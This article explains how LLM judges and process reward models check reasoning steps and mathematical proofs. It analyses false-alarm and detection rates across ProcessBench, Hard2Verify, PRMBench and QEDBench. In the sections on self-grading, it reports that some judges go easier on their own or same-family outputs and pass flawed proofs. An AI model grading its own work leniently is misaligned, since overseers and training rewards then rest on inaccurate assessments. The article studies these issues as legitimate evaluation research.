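# Do LLM judges mark correct reasoning steps as wrong? False alarms in automated checking of chains of thought

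## What is a false alarm in step-by-step checking, and how is it counted?

A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a large language model produces before it gives its final answer. These chains often contain mistakes, even when the final answer is right. There are far too many for people to read, so developers have other language models, called judges, check them, often one step at a time. A judge can miss an error by accepting a wrong step, or raise a false alarm by marking a correct step as wrong.

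Researchers use the verdicts of such judges to score models on benchmarks and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Developers also use them to filter training data. They also turn the verdicts into rewards for training the next model, as the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes.

### Steps and judges

A step is a segment of a solution that receives its own verdict, usually a paragraph or a sentence. The boundaries between steps are partly arbitrary. Many models put a blank line between steps, but *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some solutions came in short, incomplete fragments while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. To even out the steps, *ProcessBench* removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones. Much later work relies on its collection of 3,400 solutions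 to mathematics problems, in which human experts marked the first error.

The simplest judge is a prompted critic, a general-purpose language model that receives the problem, the numbered paragraphs of the solution and an instruction to look for mistakes. It usually writes out its check before giving a verdict. A trained critic works the same way, but its developers have trained it further to criticise solutions.

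A process reward model (PRM), by contrast, is a language model with a small added component that outputs a number. Developers train the two together on steps with known labels. The PRM gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1, with no explanation. To get a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every step that scores below it as wrong.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. The numbers below are invented.

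| | Judge flags the step | Judge passes the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is wrong (100)** | 80 caught errors | 20 missed errors |
| **Step is correct (900)** | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the judge flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
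- The precision of a flag is the share of flags that fall on wrong steps: 80 of 170, or 47%.

So a judge with a false-alarm rate of only 10% can be wrong in more than half of its objections, because precision also depends on how many steps contain errors. If 500 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, and the judge still caught 80% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct steps, it would catch 400 errors and raise 50 false alarms. Its precision would then be 89%.

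A false-alarm rate alone is a poor measure of a judge. A rule that never rejects anything has a false-alarm rate of zero, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) note in *E-valuator*, but it also catches no errors. One simple summary of both rates is the Youden index, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.7 for the judge in the table, and zero for any judge whose flags are unrelated to whether a step is correct.

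These rates can also be calculated for whole solutions. Under the usual strict rule, a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and a judge rejects it by flagging even one step. Step-level and solution-level rates are not interchangeable, because a judge has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long solution.

### Who decides that a step is correct?

A false alarm is a disagreement with a reference label, so the accuracy of the count depends on the accuracy of the labels. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts with doctoral-level mathematics check each solution, and kept it only if three agreed on the verdict. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, and they warn that some labels may still be inaccurate, especially on olympiad problems. Their broad definition of an error includes miscalculations, invalid deductions, and missing justifications that affect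 a solution's validity. Reasonable people can disagree about the last kind, because it depends on how much a proof must spell out.

In one case from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checking agent rejected a proof that inverted a matrix entry by entry, because the stated condition on the matrix allowed zeros on its diagonal. The human expert had accepted the proof on the unstated convention that matrices of this type have strictly positive diagonals. The rejection counted as a false alarm, even though the agent's objection was correct on the literal text.

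Incomplete error labels inflate the count of false alarms. In one test set used in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the only known errors were those the checked papers' own authors had disclosed. A flag on a real but undisclosed error is therefore counted as a false alarm, so the measured rate is an upper bound on the true rate.

Using the final answer as the reference is even riskier. The ProcessBench experts found a faulty step in 51.8% of 500 solutions that reached the correct answer to hard competition problems. A study that treated a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning would count every justified objection to those solutions as a false alarm.

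Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to classify. Suppose a solution wrongly computes x = 2 and then does flawless algebra with that value. Zheng and colleagues regard it as debatable whether the algebra is correct, and ask only for the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,860 labelled steps from recent competition problems, counts every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. A judge that flags the algebra therefore catches an error under this rule, but would raise a false alarm under a rule that assessed each step on its own.

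### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

In statistics, a "positive" is a result that indicates the thing a test is meant to detect. When a judge checks for errors, a positive is a step flagged as wrong, and a false positive is a correct step flagged as wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* uses the term this way in the heading "False Positives (Rejecting Valid Proofs)". *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) follows the same convention, so a high false-negative rate there means a tendency to accept flawed proofs.

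Work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on rewards from an automatic check of each answer, mostly uses the terms the opposite way. A positive there is an accepted answer, so *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) both call the rejection of a correct response a false negative.

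| Plain term | If "positive" means "error found" | If "positive" means "accepted" |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| Missed error | False negative | False positive |
| False-alarm rate | False-positive rate = 1 − TNR | False-negative rate = 1 − TPR |
| Detection rate | TPR (also recall, or power) | TNR |

The true-positive rate (TPR) and true-negative rate (TNR) are the easiest figures to misread, because papers differ on whether a "positive" is a correct item or an error. Pandit and colleagues define TPR as accuracy on correct items, as do *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026). In those works, a TPR of 95% means that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. A reader used to the other convention would think the judge catches 95% of errors, which may be far from true. Both conventions appear in recent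 papers on checking proofs, so the field of study doesn't show which one a paper uses. The Youden index is the same under either convention.

### Two tasks, and a score called F1

Benchmarks give judges one of two tasks. In the first, the judge labels every step as correct or wrong, which directly gives a false-alarm rate per step. In the second, the judge identifies the first wrong step or states that there is none. ProcessBench uses the second task. A critic answers with the number of the paragraph that contains the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none. For a PRM, the answer is the first step that scores below the threshold.

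A judge's score can depend on how it is asked to find the first error. Pandit and colleagues had judges name the step directly and, separately, label every step, with the first step marked wrong counted as the answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52 to 63 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45 to 34.

Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies. Call *a* the share of wrong solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and *c* the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. Their headline figure is the harmonic mean of the two:

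score = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

They call the harmonic mean of *a* and *c* F1, but it differs from the standard statistical F1, which combines precision with recall. Pandit and colleagues call it "Balanced F1" to avoid the confusion. The harmonic mean is low when either *a* or *c* is low. A judge that passes everything has *a* = 0 and *c* = 100%, so it scores zero, while its ordinary average is 50. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came close to this on Hard2Verify's first-error task, with an ordinary average of 49.4 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

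The false-alarm rate per solution is 1 − *c*. A judge that rejects a wrong solution but points to the wrong step gets no credit, so *a* can be well below the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. If the step it points to comes before the real error, the judge has flagged a correct step, but this lowers *a* and doesn't change *c*. The 1 − *c* rate therefore leaves out false alarms inside wrong solutions.

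Neither accuracy measures whether the judge's stated reason is correct. *AdvancedMathBench* also had a second model assess the explanations and error locations that judges gave for their verdicts on proofs. When those also had to be correct, the judges' average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points.

The score combines two accuracies, so it can hide which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. The counts below, calculated from published percentages, are for two judges from ProcessBench on grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset.

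| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (prompted critic) | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (PRM) |
|---|---|---|
| First error correctly named, of 207 wrong solutions | 84 (40.6%) | 50 (24.2%) |
| Passed, of 193 correct solutions | 64 (33.2%) | 190 (98.4%) |
| False alarms, of 193 correct solutions | 129 (66.8%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| Score | 36.5 | 38.8 |

The scores are about two points apart, but the critic rejects two thirds of the correct solutions and the PRM almost none, while the PRM locates far fewer of the errors. A rejection by the PRM is also much stronger evidence that a solution contains an error. The published figures do not give the exact number of wrong solutions that each judge rejected, but they imply that between 39% and 62% of the solutions the critic rejects contain an error, compared with 94% to 99% for the PRM.

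Exact ties occur too. On olympiad problems Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct both score 46.7, with false-alarm rates per solution of 30.1% and 5.9%.

The same model's false-alarm rate can change with how its answer is obtained. The critic's figures in the table come from a majority vote over eight sampled answers. When Zheng and colleagues instead took a single answer, choosing the most probable word at each point, the critic's false-alarm rate on the same solutions dropped from 66.8% to 33.7%.

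### Moving the threshold

With a PRM, the balance between the two kinds of mistake is partly a choice. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a four-step solution to a seating problem, which its PRM scored 0.97, 0.99, 0.11 and 0.19. The first error is a wrong multiplication in step 3.

With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM correctly flags step 3. At 0.10, no step scores below the threshold, so the PRM misses the error. At 0.98, the first step it flags is step 1, which is correct. This is a false alarm, and on the first-error task it also means the PRM gets no credit for finding the error in step 3.

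The same pattern appears across the whole benchmark. As Sun and colleagues raised the threshold, accuracy on correct solutions gradually fell. Accuracy on wrong solutions rose at first and then dropped sharply, presumably because early false alarms began to pre-empt the real errors. This drop cannot occur when a judge labels every step, because a higher threshold can then only catch more errors, though it also raises more false alarms.

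Sadhuka and colleagues had a judge score an AI agent's progress on question-answering tasks after each action, and counted a run as successful if its final answer was correct. Rejecting every run whose score ever fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but also rejected 60% of the successful ones. A stricter rule applied to the same scores cut false alarms to 12%, but detection fell to 36%. The 0.4 threshold was meant to hold false alarms to 40%, well below the actual 60%. A judge's score is not a false-alarm probability, so a threshold needs to be tested on examples with known labels.

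Papers choose the threshold differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) tries many values and keeps the one with the best F1. For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that scored best on grade-school problems and used it for all the other problems. On olympiad problems, the larger PRM then rejected 68.1% of correct solutions. Some of these false alarms came from a badly placed threshold. Fitting the threshold to the olympiad problems reduced the rejection rate to 51.9%, and the PRM also located slightly more of the errors (18.9% against 17.9%).

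Critics that answer in words have no such setting, but changing their instructions can have a similar effect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, rewording the prompt changed the same models' rates of both kinds of mistake.

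## How often do judges flag correct steps in mathematics solutions?

False alarm rates vary widely between judges. On the same 406 correct solutions to competition problems, OpenAI's o1-mini raised a false alarm on about 5% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 97%, according to the accuracies Zheng and colleagues published with ProcessBench.

### Judges from 2024 on ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions generated by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which reach olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Their experts found no error in 1,179 solutions and at least one error in the other 2,221.

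The first number in each cell below is the false-alarm rate per solution. The second is the share of wrong solutions in which the judge correctly identified the step with the first error.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% / 88.9% | 4.9% / 83.5% | 4.4% / 80.2% | 8.3% / 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% / 70.0% | 23.4% / 54.4% | 41.6% / 45.8% | 34.4% / 45.2% |
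| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.7% / 81.6% | 20.7% / 78.1% | 45.4% / 61.4% | 32.0% / 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3.1% / 62.8% | 6.9% / 46.3% | 7.4% / 38.7% | 9.1% / 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.0% / 15.5% | 3.2% / 14.8% | 8.3% / 7.7% | 12.0% / 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.8% / 44.4% | 97.3% / 41.9% | 98.5% / 32.4% | 99.2% / 32.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (PRM) | 1.0% / 33.8% | 27.8% / 21.7% | 56.9% / 8.2% | 54.8% / 9.6% |
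| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 4.7% / 53.1% | 9.9% / 48.0% | 12.7% / 35.7% | 13.7% / 29.8% |

Most of these models are from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence of how the best current judges perform. The rates are still useful for seeing how judges go wrong.

Zheng and colleagues tested 19 prompted critics. Ten of them rejected fewer than 10% of the correct MATH solutions, but only one of those ten, o1-mini, also located more than half of the first errors. Four critics, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rejected more than half of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct also has 7 billion parameters, but it rejected only 3% of the correct solutions and located only 15% of the first errors.

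Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected almost every solution. It still located the error in 41.9% of the incorrect MATH solutions, compared with 35.4% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which rejected only 24.4% of the correct ones. Many errors in MATH solutions occur in the first four steps, so a judge that always objects to an early step will often locate the error.

Some judges raise more false alarms on harder problems. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8.8% of correct solutions on GSM8K and 41.6% on OlympiadBench, while the rates for o1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct hardly rose. GPT-4o's increase is only partly due to longer solutions, which give it more chances to flag a step. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If every step in a benchmark had the same independent chance of a false alarm, GPT-4o's rate per step would be about 1.8% on GSM8K and 6.0% on OlympiadBench.

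The two PRMs in the table differ even more. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B rejected 1% of correct grade-school solutions and 57% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, and it found a smaller share of the errors as the problems got harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K rejected 4.7% and 12.7% of the same two sets of correct solutions. People labelled the steps used to train the Qwen model, whereas software estimated the labels for the RLHFlow model by sampling continuations of each step. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the sampled labels are the problem, although the two PRMs also started from different base models.

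### Votes, single answers and unreadable ones

The near-tie between GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview on MATH is misleading because Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers from each open model but used only one answer each from GPT-4o and o1-mini. With a single answer, QwQ-32B-Preview had a false-alarm rate of 45.8% on MATH, about twice GPT-4o's 23.4%. It also located fewer of the first errors, 58.6% compared with 78.1% with voting.

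Some of the apparent false alarms may be formatting failures rather than objections. The critics had to end their answers with a paragraph number in a box, and Zheng and colleagues do not say how they scored answers without a boxed number. If they counted these as wrong verdicts, a missing boxed number on a correct solution would look like a false alarm.

With single answers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed only 20.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions, probably because most of its answers contained no usable paragraph number. It did not name the right step in any of the 207 wrong solutions. A judge that really flagged a step in 80% of solutions, each about five steps long, would sometimes have picked the right one by chance. With majority voting, the same model passed every correct GSM8K solution.

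Formatting failures are a much less plausible explanation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 97%. That model often gave usable answers, since it named exactly the right paragraph in 42% of the wrong solutions.

### How often do the experts disagree?

A judge can also be right to reject a solution that the experts passed. Zheng and colleagues report that the experts, despite having the reference solutions, hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

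The published agreement figures give a rough idea of how often a single expert would raise a false alarm. Each label needed three matching verdicts, so each expert beyond the third means one dissent. Of the Omni-MATH solutions labelled "correct", 80.1% needed three experts, 13.7% needed four (one had reported an error) and 6.2% needed five (two had). In total, 8.0% of the individual verdicts on these solutions reported an error that the majority did not find. The same calculation gives 1.5% for GSM8K, 3.7% for MATH and 6.5% for OlympiadBench.

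Measured against the majority, o1-mini rejected correct solutions about as often as a single doctoral-level expert did. The comparison makes the experts look somewhat more reliable than they are, because it leaves out the discarded solutions, on which they disagreed most. A lone expert who disagrees with the majority is also sometimes right, so mistakes in the labels could account for a good part of a judge's false-alarm rate when that rate is around 5%.

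Errors that the experts missed can't explain why GPT-4o flagged 41.6% of the OlympiadBench solutions labelled correct. For its false-alarm rate to fall to o1-mini's level, more than a third of those solutions would need to contain a missed error. If that many did, o1-mini would be unlikely to have passed 95.6% of the same solutions, since it located 80% of the known errors.

The experts agreed less on wrong solutions. The first three were unanimous on 47.8% of the wrong solutions in Omni-MATH and 59.4% of those in MATH, partly because they had to agree on which paragraph contained the first error as well as whether there was one. The "no error" labels are therefore more reliable than the labels for where an error starts.

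Discarding solutions also left a set of relatively clear cases, while a judge in ordinary use has to deal with unclear ones too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have biased the mix of problems. False-alarm rates on unfiltered solutions could well be higher, but measuring them would require agreement on how to count false alarms.

### Newer judges on harder proofs

Hard2Verify tests judges from 2025 on much harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours labeling the solutions. Each solution went through one round of marking and three rounds of review.

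The annotators marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) as correct. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct from start to finish. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 of these in 72 attempts. With so few fully correct solutions, wrongly flagging one more of them raises a judge's false-alarm rate per solution by 2.4 percentage points.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges: 23 prompted critics and 6 PRMs. The last two columns below are counts calculated from their percentages.

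| Judge | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps caught | Correct solutions rejected when labelling every step (of 42) | Correct solutions rejected when naming the first error (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 78.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 78.6% | 8 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 6.9% | 57.3% | 4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7% | 47.6% | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 43.7% | 1 | 8 |
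| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3.2% | 15.3% | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 14.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.6% | 10.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.6% | 13.2% | 8 | 21 |

Of the 23 critics, 20 flagged fewer than 10% of the correct steps when they labelled every step. Most of them failed by passing wrong steps instead. When Pandit and colleagues ranked the critics from strongest to weakest, the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero, while the share of correct steps accepted rose gradually towards 100%. GPT-4.1, for example, flagged only 19 of 1,080 correct steps but passed 670 of the 780 wrong ones.

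The ranking roughly matches how well the models solve such problems themselves. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions. They looked closely at one mid-ranking critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it repeatedly accepted incomplete arguments. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, although the annotators caught the gap.

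The strongest critics raised more false alarms than many weaker ones, but most of their flags fell on wrong steps. GPT-5 flagged 61 correct steps and 614 wrong ones, so 91% of its flags fell on wrong steps, compared with 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this set, 42% of the steps are wrong, and both percentages would be lower on solutions with fewer wrong steps.

A few judges did worse than chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged correct steps slightly more often than wrong ones. Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 48.5% of correct steps and 25.5% of wrong ones, although Pandit and colleagues had tuned its threshold on solutions from the same benchmark.

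### The wording of the task changes the rate

Of the 23 judges, 19 rejected far more correct solutions when asked to name the first error than when asked to label every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected 20 of the 42 correct solutions when asked to name the first error and 8 when asked to label every step.

Unreadable answers are unlikely to explain Gemini's result, because they would also have hurt its performance on wrong solutions. When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini directly for the first error in those solutions, it named the right step in 52.5% of them. Their other figures imply 51.3% when they derived the first error from Gemini's step-by-step labels. Asking directly therefore produced 12 more false alarms and almost no improvement in locating the first error.

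Pandit and colleagues suspect that a model checks each step more closely when it has to label every one. The instruction may also contribute, since the judge is told to identify the first incorrect step and only later told that there may be none.

Judges also look for the first error in ProcessBench, so its false-alarm rates may be higher than if the same judges labelled every step. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejected 24 of the 42 correct solutions when looking for the first error in Hard2Verify, but fewer than 10% of the correct solutions in each part of ProcessBench.

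### Solutions with planted errors

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use mistakes that models made on their own, while *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted ones. It starts from correct solutions in PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions with human labels for each step. GPT-4o rewrote these solutions to include a particular kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked 10% of the items and judged over 92% of those changes to be sound, so the labels are less certain than those of the other two benchmarks.

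GPT-4o flagged 17.1% of the correct steps and caught 58.2% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking flagged fewer correct steps (11.0%) but also caught fewer wrong ones (49.8%). Many of the PRMs passed nearly every step. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, for example, flagged 5.0% of correct steps and 13.0% of wrong ones. Math-Shepherd-7B flagged far more, at 48.5% of correct steps and 61.1% of wrong ones. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to favour positive verdicts.

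The same paper reports two very different results for one PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B. In the detailed results, it flagged 11.5% of correct steps and caught 42.7% of wrong ones. In a shorter comparison, it flagged 69.9% and caught 79.7%. A different threshold could explain the gap. Neither pair of figures is safe to quote alone.

GPT-4o's false alarm rate of 17.1% per step on PRMBench is surprisingly high, given that its per-solution rates on ProcessBench correspond to somewhere between 2% and 6% per step. Most of the difference probably comes from correct steps in solutions that also contain a planted error. On the 165 PRMBench solutions with no errors, GPT-4o scored 99.2 out of 100, so it can have raised few false alarms there.

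### What counts as a correct step?

The steps that follow an error are the most likely source of these extra flags. An average PRMBench solution has about 13 steps, with the first error near step 8, but only about two steps are labeled wrong. Several later steps are therefore labeled correct even though they come after a mistake.

Song and colleagues print one such solution in full. It tries to calculate a product of cosines, switches to an irrelevant formula in step 8, and still reaches the correct value, 1/8, in step 15. Step 16 is a remark that the mistake did not change the value of *x*. The reference labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong and step 16 as correct. GPT-4o and Gemini both gave step 16 a score of −100, while a fully accepted step got 100. Both scores count as false alarms, although many readers would agree with the judges.

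The same verdicts would probably count as caught errors under Hard2Verify's stricter rule for steps that build on a mistake. Pandit and colleagues also tell the judges about this rule in the prompt. This lowers the false-alarm rate on Hard2Verify compared with PRMBench, regardless of any difference between the judges.

The benchmarks also differ on steps that are true but unnecessary. PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error, and Song and colleagues ask judges to score redundancy as well as validity. In the part of PRMBench that tests for redundancy, GPT-4o flagged 33.5% of the correct steps, about twice its overall rate, while catching 70.4% of the redundant ones. The original solutions also contain filler. Step 7 of the cosine example is only a statement that the sines still need computing, but it is labeled correct, so a judge that flags it as unnecessary is marked as raising a false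 alarm even though the objection is reasonable.

Steps with little justification are harder to classify. Hard2Verify's annotators had to reject unfounded leaps, but if a solution said that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to check whether the argument carried over and could accept the step if it did. A judge that rejected such an acceptable step for lacking details would raise a false alarm. In ProcessBench, the experts decided when a missing justification mattered, but the judges had no guidance on this. Zheng and colleagues prompted them to find the earliest error without explaining what counts as one, so some of the disagreements may be about the standard of proof rather than the mathematics.

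Labels can also be biased towards the judges' verdicts. Pandit and colleagues allowed their annotators to use language models, and an annotator who relied on one might accept its mistaken objection or overlook an error because the model did. Their paper gives no agreement rate between annotators, so it's difficult to say how much this matters.

### Do judges go easier on their own work?

Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 7.1% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 14.9% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted correct steps more often in its own solutions than in other models', but its rates varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted almost every step, regardless of which model had written it.

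Gemini's result may reflect leniency towards reasoning like its own, or Gemini may simply follow that reasoning better and so misunderstand fewer correct steps. If it is lenient, it should also miss more of its own errors, and its detection rate was lowest on its own solutions. But GPT-5's detection rate was also lowest on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be hard to spot. The comparison also uses different steps for each author, and GPT-5's correct steps may be harder to check than Gemini's.

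A much larger comparison suggests that judges are lenient, though mainly in that they miss errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran 37 models on nine sets of problems, from mathematics and Sudoku to factual questions. The models judged their own answers, those of models in the same family and those of models in other families. They ruled on whole answers, not individual steps. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs without a readable verdict, so formatting failures do not inflate their count of rejected correct answers.

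Larger judges rejected fewer correct answers, both overall and within each model family. Their results on wrong answers were less consistent. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

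Training a model to reason had a similar effect. In two generations of Qwen models, the trained versions rejected fewer of their own correct answers than the untrained versions did, but accepted more of their own wrong ones. A drop in false alarms on a model's own work is therefore weak evidence that the model has become a better judge.

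## How often do judges reject correct written proofs?

There is little room to argue about what counts as an error in a calculation, but much more in a proof, because every proof omits something. A judge has to decide which omissions matter, so many false alarms on proofs are disagreements about how much the writer had to spell out. The matrix proof with the unstated convention, described earlier, is an example.

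*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats whether a claim has enough justification as inherently subjective. A marking guide for one problem in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the difference between enough justification and too little can be. The problem concerns a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. It assumes that any set containing exactly half of the points has at least a certain number of neighbours. The standard proof needs the same fact for larger sets, and it holds for them because a larger set contains a half-sized one and has all of the smaller set's neighbours.

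Under the guide, a proof that leaves out that last sentence passes with 0.9 out of 1 if the writer clearly had the argument in mind. It fails with 0.75 if the writer seems to believe that the assumption covers larger sets directly. The judge has to work out which is the case from the rest of the proof.

### Seven judges on university mathematics

QEDBench has 272 problems in ten fields, drawn from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Scores could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass. By that measure, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

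Seven language models then graded the same proofs. The paper's "harshness rate" is the false-alarm rate per proof, and its "leniency rate" is the share of flawed proofs that the judge passed. The table gives both rates under the stricter of two marking standards. The last column is calculated from these rates and the experts' overall pass rate.

| Judge | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed | Share of rejections that fell on correct proofs |
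|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 35.1% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11.0% | 34.4% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 10.1% | 39.4% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.9% | 41.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.7% | 41.1% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6.3% | 59.5% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.4% | 72.1% | 20% |

Gonzalez and colleagues mainly find that several judges are too generous, and the table supports this. Every judge passed at least a third of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed almost three quarters. One problem asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. The experts failed the attempts that "proved" it, but nearly every judge gave them a score of 0.9.

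False alarms were still common enough to matter. Correct proofs outnumbered flawed ones by about two to one. Per 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected about 109 and wrongly passed about 113. Even with Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, the experts had passed one in five of the proofs it rejected.

A judge's overall pass rate doesn't show how often it makes either kind of mistake. Under the more relaxed standard, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge. But it also rejected 12.3% of the correct proofs, the highest false-alarm rate of the seven judges under that standard, and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones, so its mistakes largely cancelled out in the overall rate.

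### Two marking standards

The more relaxed standard, which Gonzalez and colleagues call the expert rubric, allows well-known graduate-level theorems and lets writers skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric, used for the table above, calls for textbook methods and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics for each problem, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked the drafts, and the experts revised them.

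Switching to the course-specific rubric made the judges slightly stricter:

| Judge | Correct proofs rejected: expert → course-specific | Flawed proofs passed: expert → course-specific |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3% → 16.1% | 39.6% → 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9% → 11.0% | 38.0% → 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | under 3% → 3.4% | 74.8% → 72.1% |

The two approximate figures follow from the judges' overall pass rates. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' scores fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standard for a good proof largely overrides the instructions in its prompt.

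The experts, however, graded only under the expert rubric. A judge that applied the course-specific rubric correctly would reject some proofs that the experts had correctly passed under theirs, and each rejection would count as a false alarm. Some of DeepSeek-V3's increase may therefore come from following the stricter rubric. The small change for GPT-5.2 Pro could mean either that the model didn't apply the stricter rules or that few of the proofs broke them.

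The judges also had to return a score before writing any justification, which could have made them careless. But when Gonzalez and colleagues looked at runs in which the judges could write an analysis, the judges often identified a serious flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

### Do judges object to steps that experts leave out?

The judges were harsher than the experts in some fields and more generous in others. On average, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. In combinatorics, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 0.30 and 0.36 higher.

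Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges are harsh in complex analysis because they penalise valid solutions that lack an explicit derivation, while experts accept a routine contour integration (a standard way of evaluating integrals) without seeing every line. This is plausible, but they infer it from average scores, not from a count of the judges' objections. The gap may also come from only a few problems. When the same team checked which problems had solutions online, only six of those it could classify were in complex analysis.

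Experts do not always forgive an omission either. In one algebra problem, several proofs relied on the standard, easily proved fact that an isomorphism between two fields containing the rational numbers leaves every rational number unchanged. The experts listed the missing justification among their complaints about the proofs by GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and both proofs scored 0.75, a fail. By the experts' standard, a judge that accepted the omission would have missed an error in each proof. Some of the generosity in the first table therefore also reflects a difference in standards.

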